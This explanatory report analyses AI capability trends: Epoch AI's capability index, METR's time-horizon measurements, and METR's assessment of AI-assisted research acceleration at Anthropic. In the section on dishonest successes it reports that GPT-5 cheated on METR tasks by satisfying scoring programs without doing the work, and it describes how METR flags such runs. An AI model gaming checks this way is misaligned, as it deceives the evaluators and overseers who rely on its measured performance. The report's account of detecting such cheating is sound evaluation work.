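When Epoch AI collected its data on 1 September 2026, no model had scored higher than Claude Fable 5, which was released on 9 June with a score of 162.5. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had come close. The trend line had risen to 164.5 by 13 August, 2 points above Claude Fable 5's score.

Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for that date ran from 161.2 to 169.9, which includes 162.5. Epoch refitted the line to 500 resampled sets of ECI scores to estimate how uncertain the line is. It then added the usual scatter of record-setting models around the line, because new records would often land a few points above or below it even if the trend continued unchanged.

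The interval applies to a new record-setting model on its release date, not to the standing record. Between records, the best score stays flat while the line climbs by about 1.2 points a month, so the standing record drops below the line whenever a couple of months pass without a new one. By the end of July 2025, o3-pro's record was 2.3 points below the line, and GPT-5 brought the record back up to it the following week. The gap was larger in November 2025, when GPT-5 Pro's record of 150.3 was below the interval's lower edge of 151.2. Five days later, Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1.

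The quiet summer of 2026 was therefore ordinary. Fable 5's score would not have fallen below the interval until mid-September, and earlier scores had also fallen below it. A series of new records near the bottom of the interval would have been a better sign of a slowdown, but the next records did not follow that pattern. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November.

### How much of the acceleration came from RL

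The acceleration began around the time developers scaled up RL, but long written-out reasoning and much greater test-time compute arrived within a few months of it. Epoch AI describes its split between reasoning and non-reasoning models as imperfect for this reason. The September update also counts every model after GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as a reasoning model, so its steeper line describes when models were released as much as how they were trained.

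DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1, provides a cleaner comparison because it has the same base model as DeepSeek-V3. In the September data, V3 scores 133.1 and R1 139.7, and their 90% intervals do not overlap. New post-training, together with the longer answers it made possible, therefore added 6.6 points without any new pre-training. At the old rate, the frontier took about a year to gain that much. This is strong evidence that post-training can produce a jump of the size seen in late 2024. It is weaker evidence about the faster climb afterwards, when developers were also changing their base models.

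Some models can answer with or without long reasoning, which helps separate test-time compute from the other causes. An Epoch AI dataset from late 2025 scores several of Anthropic's Sonnet models without reasoning and with up to about 32,000 tokens of it.

| Model | Release | ECI without reasoning | ECI with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated version) | October 2024 | 133.6 | |
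| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 136.2 | 139.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 136.3 | 140.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 138.1 | 142.5 |

With reasoning off, the Sonnet series gained 4.5 points in 11 months, or nearly 5 points a year, which is no faster than the old non-reasoning trend. With reasoning on, the total gain was 8.9 points, so about half of the improvement appeared only when the model could reason at length. The benefit of reasoning grew from 2.9 points to 4.4.

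This suggests that test-time compute was essential to the faster pace, at least for this series. It does not show how much RL contributed, because RL made the long reasoning worthwhile and may also have improved the short answers. The dataset is also old and has fewer benchmarks. Sonnet 4.5 scores 146.9 in the September data, more than 4 points higher than in this dataset, so the differences in the table are only approximate.

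The choice of benchmarks may exaggerate how general the acceleration was. Maths and programming have checkable answers, which makes them both well suited to RL and easy to test. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. A model's abilities can be uneven even within checkable subjects. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 170 using only maths benchmarks and 164 using only software engineering ones, a difference equal to about five months of progress at the recent rate. Claude Fable 5.1 was behind it overall but ahead in software engineering, at 167.

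Developers can also train models towards particular benchmarks, which raises their scores more than their usefulness. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ECI inherits this weakness and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models train this way more aggressively. Companies may also publish only their favourable results, so Epoch AI runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards. This protects against selective reporting, but not against training towards benchmarks.

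Lewis's suspicion that newer benchmarks separate models more sharply is harder to dismiss. The ECI gives each benchmark its own slope, which should correct for this if the logistic curve is right. If it isn't, a change in the mix of benchmarks could still look like a change in the pace of progress. But the time horizon has also accelerated, and it doesn't depend on the ECI's mix of benchmarks, so the mix is unlikely to explain all of the acceleration.

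The evidence indicates that post-training produced a large capability jump in models that could reason at length, and that it probably contributed a good deal to the faster progress that followed in maths and programming. The share due to RL compute alone is unknown, and an index of finished models is not suited to measuring it.

### Models that come out late or not at all

These trends all plot capability against release date, which depends on a company's decisions as well as its technical progress. A developer may withhold a finished model from the public for months while it tests the model for safety or limits access to selected customers. According to Epoch AI, partner organisations were already using Claude Mythos Preview to find software vulnerabilities when Anthropic announced it in April 2026. The model does not appear in the September ECI data, so the frontier line for that spring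 shows the best model available to the public, which may not have been the best in existence.

A two-month delay lowers a model by more than 2 points relative to the trend line, which is as large as the gap that opened in the summer of 2026. Fable 5 was about half a point above the trend when Anthropic released it. Had it been released two months earlier, it would have been almost 3 points above.

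If every model were released after the same delay, the trend line would shift to the right but keep its slope, which changes only when delays get longer or shorter. Suppose that developers' best models improve by 14 points a year, and that the delay before release grows from two months to five over one year. The public frontier would then gain only nine months' worth of progress, or 10.5 points, and the trend would seem to slow by a quarter even though developers were improving their models as fast as before. Similarly, if delays got shorter, progress would seem to speed up when it had not.

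A cancelled release can make capability gains appear to stall and then jump. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The public series therefore goes straight from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which uses a different index with its own scale, reports a 5-point gain between those two releases. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol gained 2 points. Some of Astra's larger gain may already have been present in GPT-6.1 Astra, but without a score for that model, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much.

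OpenAI's reported reasons for not releasing the model concerned its behaviour rather than a lack of ability, so the missing release is not evidence of diminishing returns. But stricter safety requirements do slow the progress that customers see, so the delay counts in a forecast of publicly available capability. A forecast of what developers have internally needs the date each model finished training, or scores for unreleased models, such as those in Anthropic's own version of the index, the AECI.

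A model's release date can be ambiguous if a company gives partners access months before it sells a safeguarded version. The same capability then has two plausible release dates, and the choice between them can move a point on the graph by more than the gain from a typical release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that its two versions are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for approved organisations. Both came out together in November, so the index can give them one date.

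## The length of tasks that models can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in a more familiar unit than points on the ECI, the time a human expert needs for the same task. The length of tasks that frontier models can complete, called their time horizon, has doubled roughly every four months since 2023. That is faster than before, and the evidence up to November 2026 shows no slowdown. But the newest models' time horizons are hard to measure because METR has few tasks long enough for them to fail.

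### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. The January 2026 version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks.

Skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt the tasks first, with roughly the same instructions and tools as the models, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains that people typically make about four attempts at a task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, so a single slow attempt counts for less than in an ordinary average. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used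 an expert's estimate instead.

METR then runs each model six times on every task, with a limit on tokens and time, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. A higher α means a more capable model, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

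If a model has a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6, each doubling of task length multiplies its odds of success by 0.55. The curve puts its chance of success at 77% on half-hour tasks, 65% on one-hour tasks and 35% on four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, which METR also reports, would be 24 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The measure doesn't account for the cost of an attempt. The model also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. For example, METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

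### A doubling time that has become shorter

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure and found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about 50 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced part of the task suite and re-measured 14 models. The estimated pace depends on both the suite and the starting date (the last column is calculated from the third).

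| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The overall figure hardly moved, partly because METR kept its old estimates for pre-2023 models. For models since 2023, the interval is 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to growth of 4.8 to 10.6 times a year.

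The new suite made recent progress look faster because it lowered the estimates for some older models and raised them for some newer ones. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so some of the drop in doubling time from 165 to 131 days comes from its choice of tasks. But both suites show a shorter doubling time for later starting dates, and Epoch AI also found, by fitting curves, that this series had sped up.

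The time-horizon scale may have exaggerated the speed-up. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same difficulty for AI. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and rises close to linearly with the logarithm of human time outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's about an hour, so models passed through this easier range during the years when the trend seemed to accelerate.

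That can't be the whole explanation, because growth stayed fast afterwards. On the January figures, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later. It doubled every 3.7 months, and all of that growth was above the flat stretch. The result depends on which two models are compared, but both of these were at or near the frontier. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. It comes from the data, since release dates aren't used to estimate the horizons.

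In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

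These figures allow a rough test for diminishing returns. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025. Doubling every seven months would have raised the frontier to about 16 hours a year later, and doubling every 131 days would have raised it to about 34. A horizon of a 40-hour working week is above both. The comparison is loose because the task suite changed in between, but it shows no shortfall. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January revision, predicted that doubling would slow in 2026 or 2027, but this has not happened so far.

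### Why the newest models are hard to place

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, looked at 19 software engineering tasks above that length. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra, who works at METR, gives the model's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

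Claude Mythos Preview was even harder to measure. In May 2026, METR added an early version to its chart at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that the suite's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The top of the interval is 6.5 times the bottom, which is about a year of progress at one doubling every 131 days. The estimate is therefore too imprecise to show whether the model kept to the trend or was many months ahead of it.

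Because there are so few failures, the result also depends more on how METR analyses the data. In a research note, METR (2026) described a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. Correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. A 20% fall is only about six weeks of progress at the recent pace, but it came from a single setting in the calculation. The estimate for Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes on the original suite, 320 on the new one, and 293 when Lewis quoted it.

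The public record is also incomplete. In August 2026, METR's page still had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. METR says that measuring a model takes at least one to two weeks and that it doesn't try to cover every release. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 before its September release, it had ten working days of access and used five difficult tasks, one of them a constrained version of an AI research competition. Five tasks can help METR judge whether a model would greatly speed up AI research, which was the purpose of the assessment, but they are too few to fit the curve it usually uses to estimate a horizon.

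METR has responded to the shortage by adding longer tasks. Doubling the number of long tasks in January reduced the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26. Faisal reports that most human times in the November suite are also estimates. The updated suite can test stronger models, but the human times for its longer tasks are less certain.

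In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated how uncertainty in human completion times affects METR's estimates. METR treats each human time as exact and leaves out failed attempts. Including the uncertainty widened the intervals around the time horizons by 14%, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

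An error shared by all the tasks moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. If every human completion time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. The slope changes only if the error grows or shrinks with task length. For example, METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility that ErnestScribbler could not test. The long tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and the trend would understate recent growth. If experts instead tend to overestimate how long the longest tasks take, the trend would overstate recent growth. Present evidence supports a fair amount of confidence in the doubling time, but any single recent horizon could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

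### Tidy tasks and dishonest successes

METR's tasks are more self-contained and clearly specified than most paid work, and a program can check the answers. Employees usually rely on earlier conversations and knowledge of an existing codebase. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and thinks its human times probably overestimate how long an expert familiar with the work would need.

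Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to researchers and businesspeople using the chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR agrees that the measurements can't support that conclusion. Its studies found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when it was scored automatically. In other fields, METR found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons.

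The gap may be large. Faisal describes a comparison by the author and investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Naam estimated that the horizon on real tasks, at an 80% success rate, was about 9 minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the time horizon on real work also doubles every 131 days, it would be less than two years behind the horizon on METR's tasks. If it grows more slowly, the lag will keep growing. METR's chart can't show which is happening, because its trend comes mainly from the kind of tasks that RL with verifiable rewards is best suited to.

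Automatic scoring also lets a model cheat by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of this. If METR counted these as successes, a model could increase its measured time horizon just by getting better at exploiting flaws in the tests.

METR checks for cheating rather than relying on its scoring programs alone. It uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review those runs and change scores where necessary. Some of the tasks that METR repaired or removed in January were easy to exploit. The checks can still miss cheating, and for a model near the limit of the suite, an undetected cheat on two or three of the longest tasks could noticeably raise the estimate, because few other tasks are that long.

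### How small gains in reliability lengthen tasks

A model's horizon can grow quickly even while its scores on short tests rise more and more slowly. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show why with a simple calculation. As in the earlier example of a ten-step job, any mistake ruins the task. If the model gets each step right with the same independent probability p, its chance of completing t steps is p^t. Setting this to 50% and solving for t gives the length at which the model succeeds half the time:

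t = ln 0.5 / ln p

Replacing 0.5 with 0.8 gives the length for 80% success.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

Raising a model's per-step accuracy by 9 percentage points, from 90% to 99%, adds 62 steps to the length of the tasks it can complete, while the next improvement, from 99% to 99.9%, adds 624 steps despite being a tenth as large.

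When the accuracy per step, p, is close to 1, the 50% length (the task length at which a model succeeds half the time) is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. A model that starts at 99% accuracy per step and keeps doubling its 50% length would go to 99.5%, 99.75% and then about 99.88%. A test of single steps would show gains of 0.5, 0.25 and about 0.13 percentage points, which look like sharply diminishing returns even though the length doubles each time.

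Sinha and colleagues' own experiments show that real models do not meet the assumptions. They gave models a list that assigned a number to each of many common five-letter words. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required accurate execution but no outside knowledge or planning. Most of the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

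Accuracy fell as the runs went on, partly because of the models' own earlier mistakes. To separate the effect of these mistakes from that of a longer text, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors, and making the models larger did not remove the effect of the errors.

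Recent reasoning models were not affected by their earlier mistakes, and they could also do far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it had to answer directly, whereas R1, which has the same base model, completed over 100. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100, and the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4, completed 432. The DeepSeek pair suggests that post-training, together with the long reasoning it makes worthwhile, can enable models to complete much longer tasks without any new pre-training.

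The assumption that steps succeed or fail independently is also wrong in a way that helps the models. In the formula, one mistake fails the whole task, but a software agent can run its program, see the error and fix it. Kwa and colleagues say time horizons have grown mainly because models have become more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes. An agent that corrects most of its errors can finish a long task even when its accuracy per step is so low that the formula predicts almost certain failure.

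GPT-5's results on METR's tasks also seem to depart from the formula. The model always solved about a third of the two-hour tasks and never solved another third. If the tasks were all chains of similar steps, it would have solved each of them about half the time. Something specific to each task, such as a skill it requires, must account for much of the difference. A longer horizon therefore comes partly from solving kinds of task that earlier models always failed. The step calculation shows how falling returns on short tests can coexist with exponential growth in task length, but it does not establish that this mechanism produced METR's trend.

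### When a long task is really many short ones

A long task in METR's sense is something like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. METR wouldn't count adding up a very long list of numbers, because several people could each add up part of it. For the same reason, it treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

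Cotra doubts that many of the longest tasks are impossible to divide. Nobody could usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, but a team with a month-long software project can write a design, split up the parts and work on them at the same time. If all large projects could be divided this cleanly, agents that could reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing the others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project precisely enough might take two months.

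One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a task would take a large team rather than one person. Short tasks would take a team roughly as long as they take one person, but a month-long project might take only a week or two. Measured this way, models' time horizons would grow more slowly at the long end, even though the models' abilities would be the same.

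## Evidence from inside Anthropic on a second acceleration

Public scores show that frontier progress sped up in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's internal data suggest that progress in its own models sped up again, starting around October 2025. There is fairly good evidence that the pace changed, but the size of the change is uncertain, and little of the evidence about its cause is public. The cause matters for forecasting because a company that gained a few months by training a larger model will fall back to its old pace, whereas one whose AI systems are speeding up its research might keep the new pace or exceed it.

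Most of the evidence uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Anthropic took Epoch AI's published method and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, so the AECI can score models that nobody outside the company has used. Few results link the private benchmarks to the public ones, so scores on the two indexes aren't directly comparable.

### A jump or a faster trend

Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of eight of its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6, which showed a rise of 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scored about 5.8 points above that line, or five months of progress at the old rate. Opus 4.7, released later, scored about 1 point above the line, within the usual scatter.

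An unusually large model would explain both results. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos costs about five times as much to use, which suggests it is about five times larger. Such an increase in training compute brings future gains forward, but a company can't repeat it every few months. Todd also considers that the results may be a fluke, or that Anthropic may have been catching up after lagging on the ECI.

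*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the Mythos jump, quotes Anthropic as attributing the gains it could identify to human research rather than AI assistance. Anthropic had interviewed the people involved but said the details were too sensitive to publish.

In spring 2026, a one-off jump and a faster trend were almost impossible to tell apart. The table compares them, assuming the old pace was exactly 13.6 points a year.

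| Points gained since October 2025 | Old pace throughout | Old pace plus a 5.8-point jump in April | 1.9 times the old pace throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| By April 2026 | 6.8 | 12.6 | 12.9 |
| By October 2026 | 13.6 | 19.4 | 25.8 |

The two explanations' predictions differ by a third of a point by April and by more than 6 points by October. The models that Anthropic trained after Mythos Preview are therefore much better evidence of which explanation is right than Mythos Preview is. The table also shows that a single growth rate can mislead, because Anthropic's average over the year would still have been 1.4 times the old rate if it had made one jump and then returned to its old pace.

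### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had access to those later models' scores. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR was not paid, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

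METR published its conclusions on 5 November. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny gives these estimates of AECI growth since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate:

| Analysis | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
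|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the same range and the same lower figure. The range matters as much as the interval because it shows how much the answer depends on METR's choice of analysis, while the interval covers only the uncertainty within one analysis. Every analysis gave some acceleration, but the smallest, 1.1, would be hard to notice in practice.

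METR suggested that the drop to 1.4 may have occurred because the figures for Anthropic's earlier models are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Another possibility is that Anthropic was partly catching up. If other companies' models were ahead in 2025, Anthropic could improve quickly in 2026 by adopting methods they had already found, and the frontier as a whole would speed up less.

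Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems) that with only the public models, one can argue that capability jumped at Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. The newer internal models do not fit that account. Including them raised the estimate to about 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had given when it released a Haiku model.

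There may have been both a jump and a faster trend. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) used Claude to redraw METR's chart with different trend lines. A jump at Mythos fitted the scores well if the line also became 1.63 times as steep afterwards. When the change in slope was delayed until ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, the line became 1.69 times as steep. On these fits, the faster trend accounts for about three quarters of the excess growth in METR's main estimate, and the jump accounts for the rest.

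The fits are informal, and dprkay warns that the scores are uncertain enough for the whole pattern to be noise. One fit also implies, implausibly, that the cheaper Opus series will soon overtake the stronger Mythos series, because without the Mythos models, the recent Opus models rise by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. A likelier explanation for the faster Opus gains is that Anthropic used Mythos to train the Opus models, which let them catch up for a while.

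Public scores have since also risen faster. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by 11.5 points from Claude Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2 in November. That is about 25 points a year, while the frontier has risen by about 14 a year since late 2024. Epoch AI's new statistical method may account for a point or so of the rise. A return to the old pace would have added only about 6 points, though two models over five months can't establish a trend.

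### What METR could not publish

METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for most of the current speedup, perhaps 80%. This is the hardest of METR's conclusions to assess because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted the reasons for it, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

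METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its staff found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could accelerate other AI developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR could not describe key intermediate measures, its estimates of algorithmic progress, or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

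The public part of the argument is mostly about timing. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025 and that AI has since become the main cause. This is compatible with Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview as the product of human research. However, of the 11 interviewed researchers whom METR quoted, dprkay counts two who mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. Another preferred an explanation that appears in the report only as a redacted "non-AI factor".

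METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. Anthropic had given it figures for training compute in each domain, so this conclusion rests on direct records, although outsiders can't see them. Training compute still contributed to progress, but it grew no faster than before. Steady growth in total compute doesn't rule out a shift from pre-training to RL, which could raise the return on the same budget. METR could have checked for such a shift in the figures it saw, but its public conclusion covers only growth.

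If METR's central numbers are right, AECI is growing at 1.9 times the old rate, and AI assistance accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, or about 0.7. Without that assistance, Anthropic would then be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate.

Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the rate of progress as a warning sign. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) quotes the April 2026 version, which compares the observed rate with the rate expected without significant AI contributions. That ratio is 1.9 divided by 1.2, or about 1.6. The July version, as Cotra describes it, uses a different baseline, the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, which gives a ratio close to 2. Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company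 had done so by mid-July.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speedup at less than a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. The public wording was accurate but gave readers little idea how close the estimate was to 2.

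METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR warned that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and that it's unclear to what extent faster progress on well-specified tasks carries over to other work.

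### Reinforcement learning that arrived late

The best-developed alternative comes from the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in a post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* written after the assessment. The argument starts from the ordinary ECI, on which the frontier's pace roughly doubled in 2024. nostalgebraist points out that this was an acceleration at OpenAI, whose models then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's models did not speed up that year, but their pace roughly doubled in late 2025, and the change is visible in the public scores.

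Each company seems to have doubled its pace once. If the industry had doubled its pace twice, it would now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, and it isn't. OpenAI's coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain its speedup, which people generally attribute to large-scale RL for reasoning. So nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's similar speedup a year later shouldn't have the same cause.

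The delayed-RL explanation does not require an implausibly large benefit from RL. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the difference due to RL. At 1.9 times its old rate, Anthropic gained about 12 points more in a year than it otherwise would have. The two indexes have different scales, so the comparison is only rough.

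The timing is harder to judge. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the break, so the explanation works only if Anthropic used RL on a small scale at first and expanded it much later. That is possible, because Ord estimates that in late 2025 Anthropic still had a little room for cheap increases in RL.

Some of METR's evidence counts against the explanation. METR saw internal measures of both pre-training and RL, spoke to the researchers who did the work, and still attributed most of the current speedup to AI. Its finding on compute rules out the simplest version, in which a larger RL budget made total training compute grow faster. But METR conceded that non-AI factors probably mattered in late 2025, when the break occurred, so late RL could have started the acceleration and AI assistance sustained it.

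The two explanations imply different rates of future progress. OpenAI's scores rose roughly linearly after its break, so if Anthropic is repeating that experience, its progress should settle at the new pace. It might even slow once RL can no longer grow faster than the rest of training, and dprkay thinks RL's share may already be too high to double again. If AI assistance is the main cause, the pace could keep rising as the models improve.

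Developers can measure pre-training loss before RL begins, so they can use it to separate the effects of RL from those of other research. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses figures that OpenAI published for 13 models, tested on unseen material from its codebase. The loss, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

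RL on the finished base models can't explain that change, so OpenAI's second acceleration must have another cause. AI-assisted research is one candidate. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied the research accumulated in that time all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model codenamed Spud, released around the time of the break, in similar terms. The argument is similar to nostalgebraist's, but the delayed ingredient is different.

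OpenAI's broader capability scores did not show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), three METR researchers suggested in December that the mismatch might arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. METR presented this as a hypothesis and had reviewed it less thoroughly than its usual reports. Whatever the reason, a base model can improve much faster without an equal change in the finished model's scores.

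On 4 December Anthropic published its own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, cautions that loss does not capture what RL adds. A steady loss curve alongside faster-growing AECI scores would suggest that the gains came from post-training. It would not show whether people or AI systems found the improvements, since AI can speed up RL research too.

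### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI is helping its developers, it could offset diminishing returns. Researchers usually find the easier improvements first, so each further one takes more work. METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, according to Mowshowitz, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take much more than a twofold boost from AI.

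Cotra starts by splitting a model's capability into two factors:

effective compute = training compute × compute multiplier

The compute multiplier represents gains from better algorithms and architectures. If it doubles, the same chips do the work of twice as many. Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add on a logarithmic scale.

In Epoch AI's figures, for example, training compute contributes fivefold growth a year and better software contributes sixfold. The natural logarithms of these factors are about 1.6 and 1.8, which add up to 3.4. If compute still contributes 1.6, doubling the total to 6.8 requires 5.2 from software, or 2.9 times as much as before. Cotra's own figure is 2.5 to 3 times, which Cotra widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

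Research also needs chips for experiments as well as people. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas relation, a standard formula in economics, with equal weight on the two:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

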